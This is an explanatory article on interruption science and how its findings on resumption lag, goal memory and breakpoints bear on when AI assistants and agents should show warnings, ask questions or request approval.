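# Interruption science and the timing of safety interventions in interactive AI

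## What is an interruption, and which AI safety measures interrupt people?

Interruption science is the study of how interruptions affect people's performance and how to make them less damaging. It is a branch of human factors research, which fits machines and procedures to the people who use them, and it draws on cognitive psychology and human–computer interaction. Most of its evidence comes from cockpits, offices, hospitals and on-screen laboratory tasks. It now also applies to interactive AI systems, because some of their safety measures interrupt what a person is doing. A chatbot may warn its user, refuse a request or suggest a break. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input between them, may stop to ask a question or get permission.

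The psychologists Deborah Boehm-Davis and Roger Remington define an interruption as the suspension of one stream of work before it is complete, with the intention of returning to finish it. The suspended work is the primary task. Couffe and Michael (2017), in *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, keep both parts of this definition and add that an event must introduce a new task. The event may be external or come from the person's own thoughts, and it may be expected or unexpected.

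Researchers disagree about that last point. *Interruption science as a research field* starts from an analysis of definitions in 247 publications, and it treats unexpectedness as essential and the intention to resume as optional. On that view, a checkpoint, which is a planned point where an agent stops so that a person can check its work, is not an interruption for anyone who expects it. It is an interruption under Boehm-Davis and Remington's definition. Their definition seems better for AI systems, because an expected stop still takes people away from other work and they still have to work out where they left off.

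An interruption also differs from doing two things at once. Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst, in *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum*, put all multitasking on one scale, according to how long a person stays with one task before switching to another. Someone talking while driving may switch every second, while someone reading as pasta boils may switch after ten minutes. Interruptions belong towards this slower end. A spoken warning to a driver competes with steering for the same mental resources, which psychologists call dual-task interference, whereas a warning that covers a document on the screen suspends work on it. Distraction differs from both because it is a lapse of attention in which the person never takes up the new task. Couffe and Michael concede that the border is blurred, because people must process a distraction a little to ignore it.

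### Origins

Research on interruption dates to the 1920s, when Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina, students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, gave people small tasks and stopped them partway. According to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, the tasks in this early research included stringing beads and solving puzzles. Zeigarnik reported that people remembered unfinished tasks better than finished ones, and Ovsiankina reported that people tended to return to the unfinished ones when free to choose. Altmann and Trafton point out in *Task Interruption* that Zeigarnik's experimenter had to judge when a participant was engrossed and interrupt at that moment for the greatest effect.

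Aviation accidents made the study of interruptions urgent. In the 1940s, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones named interruptions among the causes of pilot errors and accidents. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) recounts a later disaster at Detroit, in which an air traffic controller interrupted a crew's preflight safety checklist with new taxiing instructions and a safety warning about possible windshear. The crew never went back to the checklist. They took off with the flaps set incorrectly, mistook the resulting trouble for windshear, and crashed.

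The question of when a program should step in predates chatbots by decades. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) describes the rules that Richard Burton and John Seely Brown wrote in 1979 for a program that coached pupils through mathematics games. Under one rule, the program could never coach on two consecutive moves. Under another, it could step in when a pupil was about to lose, but only to suggest moves that would prevent the loss. Burton and Brown worried that each piece of advice took away a chance for the pupil to discover something.

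### From the alert to the resumed work

A user is drafting a supply contract with an AI assistant. Clause 4 caps the supplier's liability at $100,000, but a schedule at the back sets the cap at $1 million. The assistant detects the mismatch while the user is mid-sentence in clause 9, on late payment. Trafton and Monk's *Task Interruptions* describes a timeline that fits what happens next.

The interruption begins with the alert, here a coloured marker beside clause 4. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the moment the user starts to deal with it. During the lag, the user may finish the sentence or make a mental note of the next one. Altmann and Trafton compare this to the time between a phone's first ring and answering it, and note that even a fire alarm usually leaves time to save a document. Designers decide how much of this time the user gets, and a box that covers the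 draft and blocks typing leaves none.

The user then starts the interrupting task, which is to read the warning, compare the clause with the schedule, look up the figure the parties agreed on, and correct whichever figure is wrong. Reading the message may take five seconds and making the correction five minutes, so the length of a warning is a poor predictor of how long the interruption lasts.

The resumption lag runs from the end of the interrupting task to the first action back on the primary one, in this case the first new keystroke. During the lag, the user scrolls down to clause 9, rereads the half-written sentence and tries to recall where it was going, though the memory has had time to fade.

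People do not always resume a task where they stopped. Trafton and Monk mention people who restart the whole subtask, people who never return to it, and people who skip a step because they believe they completed it when they had only reached it. The user might wrongly remember setting an interest rate for late payments and send the contract out without one. The warning would then have corrected one mistake but led to a sequence error, which is the loss of one's place in a series of steps.

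### Five kinds of safety intervention

A safety intervention is a message or action that an AI system uses to try to prevent harm or error. Five kinds are common in assistants and agents.

| Intervention | What it interrupts | Can it wait? | Does it block the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Whatever the user is doing, often the risky action itself | Until just before the harm | Only if the design demands an answer |
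| Clarifying question | The user's current work, or a wait for the result | Until the answer affects the next step | It may hold up the assistant; the user can do other things |
| Approval request | Usually some other work, while an agent runs | The request can; the agent must not act meanwhile | It blocks the agent, and the user only if the user needs the result |
| Refusal | The plan behind the user's request | Hardly, since it must come before the harmful help | It blocks that request, though not a different one |
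| Break reminder | The conversation itself | Usually, for some minutes | Not unless the system enforces the break |

The last column is more complicated for agents, because the user and the agent are both working and a message can stop either. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, includes a case in which the agent pauses its work and offers the user options to confirm a preferred workflow. The agent then waits for an answer. If the user has gone to a meeting, the agent may wait an hour without anyone having been interrupted yet.

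The kinds of measure also overlap. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes a system that decides whether an agent should carry out each action, ask the person, or refuse, so a request for approval and a refusal are possible results of the same decision.

Recent guidance for agents focuses on which actions warrant a stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five considerations: whether anyone can undo the action, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, what the action costs, and whether it is new in this context. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, has the agent call a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a set threshold, when the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, or when the agent has entered a loop or used up its allotted steps. *A2H* also asks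 designers to keep such calls few so as not to overload people. However, all eight conditions describe the agent and its action, and they leave out what the person is doing when the call arrives, which interruption science studies.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods of interruption by who or what decides when the interruption happens. His example is a person steering a drone while eight software agents monitor for news that could affect its mission. The mismatch in the contract can also illustrate these methods.

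In an immediate interruption, the warning takes over the screen as soon as the assistant finds the problem, and the user has to deal with it before typing anything else. Microsoft Word had an assistant like this in the late 1990s. Altmann and Trafton recall that when the program detected what looked like a letter, it froze the keyboard until the writer said whether they wanted help.

In a negotiated interruption, the system announces the warning and lets the user decide how to respond. The marker appears beside clause 4, and the user can open it now, later or never. The linguist Herbert Clark, whose account of conversation McFarlane uses, found that people have the same choices when they talk to each other: they can comply, agree on other terms, decline or not respond.

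In mediated interruption, an intermediary decides when to interrupt. For example, a separate program might watch the user's typing and hold a warning until the user pauses. If the program shows the warning after a maximum delay even without a pause, this is called bounded deferral. McFarlane calls mediation attractive but controversial, because someone has to supervise the mediator. A user who doesn't know that the program is holding a warning may assume the draft has no problems.

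Scheduled interruptions happen at times fixed beforehand. The assistant could save its warnings and present them every fifteen minutes, or an agent could stop at agreed checkpoints. McFarlane notes that a schedule largely turns interruptions into ordinary planned activities, so the definition that requires surprise would exclude them.

### What makes a moment good

The timing of an intervention can be judged by whether people heed it, how many errors follow, and how much it delays and annoys them.

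Researchers often report a disregard rate, the share of people who ignore a warning or act against it. This rate can combine very different responses. Kara Latorella, who studied interruptions on the flight deck, distinguishes five, which McFarlane and Latorella describe. People may fail to notice the alert, notice it without understanding it, or understand it and decide not to act. They may also stop what they are doing to deal with it immediately, or choose a suitable time to do so. The warning goes unanswered in the first three cases, but a louder signal would help only with the first and clearer wording only with the second. In the third, the user may be right not to act.

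Errors include the mistake the warning was meant to prevent and any new ones in the work it interrupted. A study that counts only one kind can make an intervention look better or worse than it is. As measures of disruption, Couffe and Michael list the total time on the primary task, the gap between one action and the next, the resumption lag, and questionnaires about feelings such as annoyance. Altmann and Trafton favour the resumption lag because people can work faster between interruptions to make up for lost time, in which case the total time would hide the disruption.

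The best time for a warning can depend on which of these outcomes matters most. If only the user's time matters, the warning about the liability cap should probably wait until clause 9 is finished. That is a breakpoint, a boundary between two steps of the work. The case for waiting is stronger if the user is in flow, a state of deep and effortless absorption in a task. But the user may copy the wrong figure into clause 12 in those few minutes, so an immediate warning is better for preventing errors. The user may be most willing to listen when about to press "send", because the consequence is then one click away, but by then the wrong cap may appear in three places and take longest to correct.

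The choice of method involves a similar conflict. Negotiation protects the user's train of thought by letting the user decide when to respond, but the user may then respond too late. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act on their own initiative, traces one answer to earlier work on notifications, which treated timing as a decision problem with four inputs: how critical the message is, how long it would have to wait, what state the person's attention is in, and how disruptive the interruption would be. Under this approach, a payment to the wrong account justifies an interruption more readily than a misplaced comma does. The difficulty is that someone must decide how much annoyance is acceptable to prevent a given amount of harm.

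### When the agent does the work

Suppose the user hands the whole contract to an agent and turns to email. When the agent reaches the liability cap and needs a figure, its request interrupts the email, which is now the primary task even though the contract matters far more. McFarlane and Latorella anticipated this in 2002, writing that an agent cannot communicate with its user without first interrupting the user's other activity. Some runs, though, don't leave time for other activity. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) discusses how to design for these short waits while an agent works.

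The closest precedent is the self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. In *Interrupted by my car?* (2019), Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues adapted Boehm-Davis and Remington's account to this handover, which they divided into ten stages. They avoid the words "primary" and "secondary" because these suggest an order of importance that drivers may not follow. They also expect people to alternate between tasks, glancing at the road between lines of an email, before they leave the email. Much depends on how much warning the driver gets. In one imagined scenario, the car gives thirty seconds' warning of roadworks, and the driver finishes the email, looks around and takes over safely. In another, the driver has ten seconds, takes the wheel without noticing that two lanes merge, and nearly crashes.

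An agent working on a contract can usually wait longer for a response than a car in traffic can. When the agent asks its user about a figure in clause 4, the user may have no earlier thought to recover, as someone returning to a half-written sentence would, because the agent wrote the clause. The user has to learn what the agent has done and why the figure matters before giving a useful answer. This time is part of the interruption, but the resumption lag doesn't include it, because that lag starts only when the user turns back to the email.

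## What does an interruption cost the person at work?

An interruption can slow a person down, lead to mistakes and cause stress, but these effects don't always occur together. In some experiments people resume without hesitating but at the wrong place, and in others they finish sooner than usual but feel worse. The researchers studied laboratory tasks and office work, not AI assistants, so applying their results to warnings and approval requests takes some inference.

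### How a suspended goal fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued in *Memory for goals* that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with each other. Psychologists had previously assumed that people keep goals in a special store, where each new goal goes on top and finishing it uncovers the previous one, intact. If so, someone returning from an interruption would always remember the old task.

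In their model, each goal has a level of activation, which determines how readily it comes to mind. When people try to recall what they were doing, they retrieve the most active goal. The user in the contract example is in the middle of clause 9 and means to set an interest rate for late payments. Thinking about this goal raises its activation, and turning to something else lets it decay. Older goals, such as fixing the delivery date in clause 7, have decayed but are still partly active. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest old goal the interference level, and a new goal has to rise above it to direct what the person does. Activation also fluctuates at random, so when a new goal is only slightly above the interference level, people will sometimes retrieve an old goal instead.

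When the assistant's warning takes over the screen, the user forms new goals, such as comparing clause 4 with the schedule. By the time the user returns to clause 9, these goals are more recent and more active than the interest rate. In the model, only a cue can then bring the interest rate back. A cue is something on the screen or in the person's mind that is linked to the goal and makes it more active. The link has to form before the person leaves the task, because the person must attend to the cue and the goal at about the same time. A half-written sentence that breaks off at "interest at a rate of" is a good cue because the user sees it both before and after the warning, and it points to only one goal.

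The equation for activation is short:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the goal's age. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone who concentrates on a goal can bring it to mind ten times a second, and T in the figures below is also in tenths of a second.

Suppose the user thinks about the interest rate for 1.5 seconds before the warning appears. Then n and T are both 15, and m is ln(15/√15), or about 1.35. If the user doesn't think about the interest rate during a ten-second warning, n stays at 15 while T grows to 115, and m falls to 0.34. After twenty seconds m is 0.02, and after thirty it is −0.17. Most of the loss over those thirty seconds comes in the first ten. In the model, a memory with m below zero can't be retrieved without a cue. A goal from the warning that has just had 1.5 seconds of the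 user's attention has an activation of 1.35, so after a ten-second warning, a cue would have to add about one unit of activation for the user to recall the interest rate instead.

It might seem that people should concentrate longer on every goal. The trouble is that a strong goal today is a strong distraction a few seconds later. Altmann and Trafton estimate the interference level as ln(n) − ½ ln(t) − s ln(1/(2s) − 1), where t is the time between one new goal and the next and s is the size of the random fluctuations. With a new goal every seven seconds and s at 0.3, their values for a puzzle they studied, the equations give these results:

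| Time spent on each goal | Activation at its peak | Interference level | Margin | Age at which activation reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.80 | −0.39 | 1.20 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 22.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 90 seconds |

Altmann and Trafton conclude that people should concentrate on each goal for about one to two seconds. With half a second, they would lose track of what they were doing long before the next goal arrived, and with three seconds, old goals would keep intruding. The puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move a pile of discs from peg to peg without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. People spent about 2.4 seconds per goal when planning their moves, which leaves room for one to two seconds of concentration and some time to use the goal. The match is loose, and the equation is a simplification.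 Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, note that the equation works reasonably well for spans of up to a few tens of seconds but may need replacing for longer ones.

### Longer and harder interruptions

If the equation is right, longer interruptions should slow people down, but each extra second should add less delay than the one before. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested this with students who were programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and the students had to follow a jittery aeroplane with the mouse until the recorder came back. In the first experiment, with 12 students, the resumption lag averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them.

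A second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, which puts the resumption lag at about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.8 seconds after 58. The increase began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Gillie and Broadbent found in an influential 1989 study that length made no difference, possibly because their shortest interruption lasted 30 seconds and they didn't measure the resumption lag. In the experiment by Monk and colleagues, wrong clicks on returning to the task also rose from 2% after 3-second interruptions to 10% after the two longest.

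Longer interruptions might also delay people's return to a task because more competing thoughts build up, rather than because the old goal decays. Monk and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the delay, because Monk had earlier found that people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, even though frequent interruptions should produce more competing thoughts.

The third experiment varied the difficulty of the interruption. One group of students saw a blank screen, another followed the aeroplane, and another heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and had to judge whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the last one. Their resumption lags averaged 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag after the letter task but only 11 after the blank screen. Monk and colleagues attribute these differences to rehearsal,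 because people with nothing else to do can keep reminding themselves of the next step. The lag still grew with the length of the blank screen, so rehearsal slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. The exact effect of length is uncertain, since the aeroplane task added about 31 milliseconds per second of interruption in the first two experiments and only 13 in the third.

A warning about a contract is probably more like the letters than the blank screen, because the user has to judge whether the assistant is right. On this evidence, a warning that the user can settle in three seconds is less disruptive than one that takes twenty. Shortening a warning that takes longer than that still saves time on the warning, but may not help the user resume work much faster. However, these delays were all fractions of a second, in a task whose details stayed on a card beside the screen. A writer who loses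 track of an argument may need much longer to resume, and the students' task did not involve following an argument.

### Losing one's place

Losing half a second hardly matters in most work, but skipping a step can. Sequence errors like this are hard to study because people seldom make them in familiar routines. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) therefore built a task that produces enough of them to measure.

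Participants repeat a cycle of seven steps in the order of the letters in the word UNRAVEL. On each step, the screen shows a letter and a digit, and the participant answers a question about them. For U, the participant says whether one of the characters is underlined or italic, for N whether the letter comes early or late in the alphabet, and for R whether the colour is red or yellow. Every display contains the material for all seven questions, so participants can't tell from it which step comes next. Each possible answer has its own key, so the experimenters can tell whether someone who made an error answered the wrong question or gave the wrong answer to the right one.

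About every six steps, a few characters replaced the display and the participant had to type them. One group of 200 students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. They made sequence errors on 5.8% of the steps immediately after an interruption, compared with 1.8% of later steps. Another 100 students typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and made sequence errors on 4.3% of the steps immediately after an interruption, compared with 2.0% of later steps. Neither group gave more wrong answers to the right question after an interruption. The longer interruptions slowed the next step only slightly, from 2.7 to 3.0 seconds, and the shorter ones did not slow it.

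Decay alone can't explain this. Typing two letters took about as long as one ordinary step of the task, and people routinely completed those steps without losing their place. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attention to one step also activates the next, and that even a brief interruption stops this activation. Skipping a step was a more common error than repeating the one just done, except after the longer interruptions, when repeating was more common.

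For safety interventions, this is the most worrying result about short interruptions. After dismissing a box in three seconds, a user can still resume in the wrong place, and may then carry on so smoothly that their logged response times look normal. The experiment exaggerates the danger for much ordinary work, because its designers removed everything that could help people keep their place. Altmann and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually found delays but no extra errors, possibly because richer displays let people work out where they had been. A half-finished contract is a fairly rich display, but a long series of settings changed from memory is not, so a marker beside the last completed step would be a simple precaution there.

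### Announcing an interruption before it takes over

In the memory model, the interruption lag matters because it is the last chance to link the suspended goal to a cue. Trafton and colleagues tested this on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned missions for a set of tanks, deciding on fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute session, they had to switch for half a minute to classifying objects on a radar screen. Nine got no notice of the switch. For the other eight, a small window showing a pair of eyes flashed up, and the tank display then stayed in view for eight seconds with the keyboard and mouse frozen.

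The employees had to think aloud, so the researchers could hear how they used the time. Those who got notice prepared for their return on an average of 13.5 of 30 occasions, compared with 3.1 for the others. People mostly prepared by deciding what to do next. One resolved to reduce a tank's ammunition "when I come back", because the tank was over its weight limit. In 79% of their remarks, people referred to something they could see on the screen.

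In the first session, the employees who got notice resumed about four seconds sooner than the others. By the second session the difference was no longer significant, because those without notice had improved. They may have learned to keep a mental note ready, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a smaller lasting benefit. The eight-second wait was also longer than the four seconds it saved. Trafton and colleagues think one to two seconds would work as well, but this estimate comes from the model, not their experiment.

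Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested a short lag before an interruption in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*. They asked students to plan six moves in a puzzle with coloured discs, then interrupted them after the third move with a mood checklist. When the checklist covered the screen immediately, the students took 6.65 seconds to make the next move. When the screen froze for two seconds first, they took 4.81 seconds. They took 4.91 seconds when the checklist appeared in a corner and left the puzzle visible, and 3.50 seconds when there was no interruption. The two-second freeze saved about as much time as it took, while the corner checklist brought about the same benefit with no wait.

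These results also count against a model proposed by John Anderson and Scott Douglass, in which people rarely prepare because they can usually work out a forgotten goal again from what is in front of them. If the model were right, neither the freeze nor the corner box should have helped. Hodgetts and Jones then ran an experiment in which a three-second freeze came before some interruptions and the discs sometimes had different colours afterwards, although the solution was the same. The freeze helped only when the colours had not changed, which fits the idea that people had used the time to link their next move to a particular disc.

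The experiments suggest that an AI assistant should use a small marker beside the work rather than a box that covers it, although a small marker is easier to miss. If the message has to take over the screen, a simple notice a second or two beforehand, with the work still in view, should help. Trafton and colleagues dropped a countdown timer after pilot studies because it seemed to distract people from preparing. Hodgetts and Jones dropped a change of background colour because it made performance worse. Their experiment with the discs also suggests that an assistant should not rewrite the user's paragraph while the user is reading its warning, since this would remove the cues the user needs on returning. These recommendations do not apply when harm is a second away, as when a payment is about to leave the account.

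### Speed and stress in office work

People who are interrupted at work can make up lost time by hurrying. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people completed interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. But they felt more stress, frustration and time pressure, and had to put in more effort. The context of the interruption made no difference.

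This doesn't contradict the laboratory results. The students with the video recorder also seem to have hurried. Monk and colleagues report that the students clicked every 0.51 seconds on average between interruptions, compared with every 0.95 seconds in sessions without any. A company that judged its assistant's warnings only by how quickly users finished might therefore conclude that interruptions were harmless, or even useful. To find the harm, it would have to ask users how they felt. It's also unclear whether people can keep up the faster pace for weeks.

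Gloria Mark's fieldwork with office workers measured how long people were away from a piece of work before they went back to it, including the interruption itself and anything else they did before returning. An interview she gave to Gallup about this research is probably the source of the claim, often repeated in popular articles, that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. Someone might leave a report for a phone call, some emails and a talk with a colleague, reopen it 23 minutes later and find the right paragraph within seconds. Some of the delay may also be voluntary, since Gallup reports Mark's finding that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted. The figure therefore doesn't show that concentration takes 23 minutes to return, and multiplying it by the number of warnings a user sees would greatly exaggerate the time lost to them.

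### Does an interruption break flow?

Many people who quote the 23 minutes worry about losing flow. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the term in the 1970s, after interviewing people such as climbers and chess players who became so absorbed in an activity that they lost track of time. Flow tends to occur when a task has clear goals and quick feedback, and stretches a person's skills without exceeding them. Programming and writing can meet these conditions, and people now often do both with AI assistants.

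Researchers measure flow mainly by asking people about it. Some use a questionnaire after the task, in which people rate their agreement with statements about their concentration, their sense of control and how time seemed to pass. Others signal people at random moments during the day and ask what they are doing and how absorbed they are. Both methods are awkward for studying interruptions. The questionnaire depends on memory and gives a single score for a period that may have included several interruptions. The signal is itself an interruption, so it ends the state the researcher wants to observe.

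Someone who stops to deal with a message is, almost by definition, no longer absorbed in the earlier task, but there is only weak evidence on how long the absorption takes to return and whether the work suffers. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions made tasks take longer but did not affect flow, stress or the pressure people felt. These results conflict with those of Mark and colleagues on both speed and stress. They also don't show that flow withstands interruptions, because people doing an assigned task for an experiment may never enter flow. Designers still have reason to protect users' absorption, since people value it for its own sake, but they have no good basis for saying how many minutes of it an interruption takes away.

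### When interruptions do no harm, or help

Some interruptions slow people down without making the result any worse. Nicholas and Cohen (2016), in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, asked students to choose between four gambles. The students could see each gamble's four possible payouts only by clicking on cells in a grid, one at a time. In half of the trials, they had to stop for eight seconds to check multiplications or judge whether a rotated letter was a mirror image. Afterwards they looked at more cells than at the same point in an uninterrupted trial, and they often went back to the top left corner, where most people start. They did not start over completely, though, and their choices were about as good as usual. The statistical evidence that the choices were no worse was modest, but stronger for the 89 students who judged letters than for the 70 who checked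 multiplications.

The students could look up whatever they had forgotten, so forgetting only slowed them down. A user comparing suppliers in a table is in much the same position, so an assistant can interrupt that user with less risk than it can interrupt a user carrying out a procedure from memory.

Interruptions can also improve performance. Monk and colleagues mention a study by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which interruptions helped people make decisions in simple tasks but hindered them in complex ones. An interruption may help by making a bored person more alert. Ariga and Lleras argue that people become used to a monotonous task and that a break makes them take up its goal afresh. An occasional question might therefore bring back the attention of someone who spends an afternoon watching an agent do routine work.

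An empty pause may also help. In *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, Altmann and Trafton (2015) gave 150 people the UNRAVEL task and blanked the screen for one second after about half of the steps, chosen at random. People made about a seventh fewer sequence errors after these pauses. They also responded about a quarter of a second faster, so each pause delayed them by only about three-quarters of a second overall. In the earlier experiment, 2.8 seconds of typing had doubled the rate of sequence errors, so the effect of an interruption seems to depend a good deal on whether it gives people something else to think about. The nearest equivalent in an AI system would be a confirmation button that stays inactive for a second before the agent takes a consequential step. But the benefit in the experiment was small, and users would have to wait every time.

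## Which moments cost least, and can software find them?

People often finish a sentence before they look up at a colleague, and researchers have long suspected that such pauses between steps are the least disruptive moments to interrupt. In 1986 the psychologists Yoshiro Miyata and Donald Norman suggested that this is because people commit mental resources to a step while they work on it and release them when they finish. They then have more attention to spare for a message until they start the next step. In the contract example, this lull comes after the user types the last word of clause 9 and before they start thinking about clause 10.

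Waiting for a breakpoint also helps memory. Someone who has just finished a clause has no half-finished one to forget, so fewer goals can fade during the interruption. Both accounts support interrupting at breakpoints, but the best breakpoint can depend on whether mental load or memory matters more. It may be when the person is making the least effort or when they have the least to remember. The breakpoint experiments below used office tasks and laboratory routines, and none involved an AI assistant.

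### Good and bad moments in office tasks

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey wanted to choose moments to interrupt without relying on their own intuition, so they asked 25 people to watch recordings of three computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began, first for large steps and then for small ones. Agreement among the viewers ranged from 60% to 80%. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most viewers noted, and the worst would be in the middle of small steps on which viewers disagreed.

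They then had 16 students correct a document, summarise a short film clip and look up a publication on a professor's website. In three-quarters of the trials, a news item filled the screen and the student had to pick a headline for it before going on. In the document task, the predicted best moment for an interruption was just after a correction, and the predicted worst was during one.

The students found the interruptions less annoying at the predicted best moments than at the worst. The paper's introduction puts annoyance 56% lower at the best moments, but its results section puts it 56% higher at the worst, which would make it only 36% lower at the best. The students also felt less frustration and time pressure at the best moments, and rated the program as more respectful of their work. The time they took to resume did not differ, but the log recorded only whole seconds, so delays as small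 as those Monk and colleagues measured would not have shown up.

An assistant that ignores breakpoints will interrupt at more or less random moments, so designers need to know whether breakpoints are better than random moments, not just better than the worst ones. Adamczyk and Bailey included random moments, but the predicted best moments were significantly better than random ones only on time pressure. With 16 students, the experiment could easily have missed other benefits. It may also have overstated the benefit of the best moments, because in two of the three tasks they came when the student only had to save the file, which left little to resume.

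Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, kept the amount of work constant and changed only when the interruptions arrived. Fifty people did main tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four four-digit numbers or answering questions about a passage. When interrupted, they had to choose a title for a news summary or decide whether to trade shares. For half of the participants, the interruptions appeared midway through a main task and covered it, while for the other half they appeared just after the participant clicked to finish one.

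People who got the extra tasks midway through the main tasks took 3% to 27% longer on them, depending on the kind of task, than on similar uninterrupted ones, while people who got the extra tasks between main tasks showed no such delay. But the two groups' overall times on the main tasks did not differ, possibly because large individual differences in speed hid the effect. The group interrupted midway rated the interruptions at 11.4 on an annoyance scale from 1 to 25, compared with 7.3 for the other group, and their anxiety rose about twice as much over the session. They also seemed to hurry through the extra tasks, finishing them about 15% faster, although this difference was not statistically significant. If the same happens with warnings, people may read them less carefully in the middle of a step.

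Harder main tasks made the extra tasks more annoying, even for people who got them between main tasks. One participant in that group wanted a break after a difficult task before doing anything else. The lull may therefore start a few seconds after a difficult task ends. If so, an assistant should wait briefly after a difficult step before showing a message.

The result for errors is harder to interpret. People who got the extra tasks midway made 0.22 errors per main task, twice as many as the others. But they made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding back some attention for the next interruption. If so, the harm came from expecting interruptions at awkward moments rather than from losing track after any particular one.

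### Large steps and small ones

A long task has many breakpoints, and an assistant would have to wait less if small ones were good enough for interruptions. Powers's master's thesis, *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (2019), compared small breakpoints with large ones. It became an article of the same name by Powers and Scerbo (2023). Fifty-four students took over a friend's plans for a weekend in Chicago, which meant choosing a hire car, scheduling some visits and picking a restaurant. Powers split each job into steps, then kept splitting those steps until she could go no further.

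A coarse breakpoint came, for example, between writing down one car's price and looking up the next car. A fine one came between reviewing a car's optional extras and writing down its price. At these points, a pop-up of about 16 words covered the student's work with an offer that needed no action, such as a discount on weekday admissions.

The students took 3.15 seconds to resume after an interruption at a coarse breakpoint and 8.60 seconds after one at a fine breakpoint. They reported a higher workload when interrupted at fine breakpoints, but about the same workload at coarse breakpoints as with no interruptions. The number of errors and the total time did not differ significantly, and neither did frustration between the two kinds of breakpoint.

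Five seconds is a large difference in this field, but the size of the steps may not explain it. At the fine breakpoints, the student had usually just found a figure, such as an admission price, and not yet written it down, whereas at the coarse ones everything was on the page. The experiment may therefore have measured how disruptive it is to interrupt someone who is trying to remember a number, which fits the memory account. It also suggests that AI assistants should not interrupt a user between looking something up and entering it. In the contract example, this rule would protect a user who has just found the agreed liability cap and is scrolling back to clause 4 to type it.

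Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, tested the mental-load account more directly, with a task in which theory predicted the load at each step. Students made six quick judgements about digits in a set order, deciding whether a digit was odd or even (A), above or below five (B), or near to or far from five (C). Between some judgements, they had to sort letters into vowels and consonants for two or four seconds.

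Earlier research suggested that people would treat the six steps as two groups of three, so an interruption between the groups, before the fourth step, should be the least disruptive. The other prediction was that in sequences beginning A-B-A, an interruption just before the third step would be more disruptive than one at the same point in C-B-A, where no task repeats. People seem to suppress a task for a while after switching away from it, so going back to A should take extra effort.

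The results from 42 students supported neither prediction fully. Interruptions added 485 milliseconds to the second step, 639 to the third and 515 to the fourth. The third step was the worst place to interrupt, but no worse in sequences with a repeated task, so the predicted effect of mental load did not appear. The boundary between the groups was a better place to interrupt than the point just before it, but no better than the first boundary in the sequence. Timing also had no significant effect on errors.

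Hirsch and colleagues suggest that people who finish a group of steps remember having completed the whole group, and that this helps them find the next step. If so, the worst moment to interrupt is one step before the end of a group, such as when a user has entered a supplier's name and address and is about to enter the account number. However, the differences in the experiment were small, and it had enough participants to detect only large effects reliably.

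### Interruptions that people come to expect

Frequent interruptions also change how people work between them. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency*, Radović and colleagues (2026) had students memorise a five-step routine, then interrupted them 24, 72 or 214 times by making them classify ten letters. The final analysis covered 89 students. Those interrupted 214 times took an average of 1.68 seconds to resume, compared with 2.34 seconds for those interrupted 24 times, and made sequence errors on 4% of resumptions, compared with 13.7%. But in uninterrupted rounds, the students in the 214-interruption group were slower, taking 1.46 seconds per step compared with 1.05 for the 24-interruption group.

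The students with more interruptions also had more practice at dealing with them. When Radović and colleagues compared only the first 23 interruptions in each group, the difference in speed disappeared, so practice probably explains it. The difference in errors remained, at 4.9% and 14.2%. Radović and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions prepare for them continually, for example by keeping closer track of their place, which helps when an interruption comes but slows them down when it does not. Bailey and Konstan proposed something similar, although in their work expecting interruptions made people less accurate.

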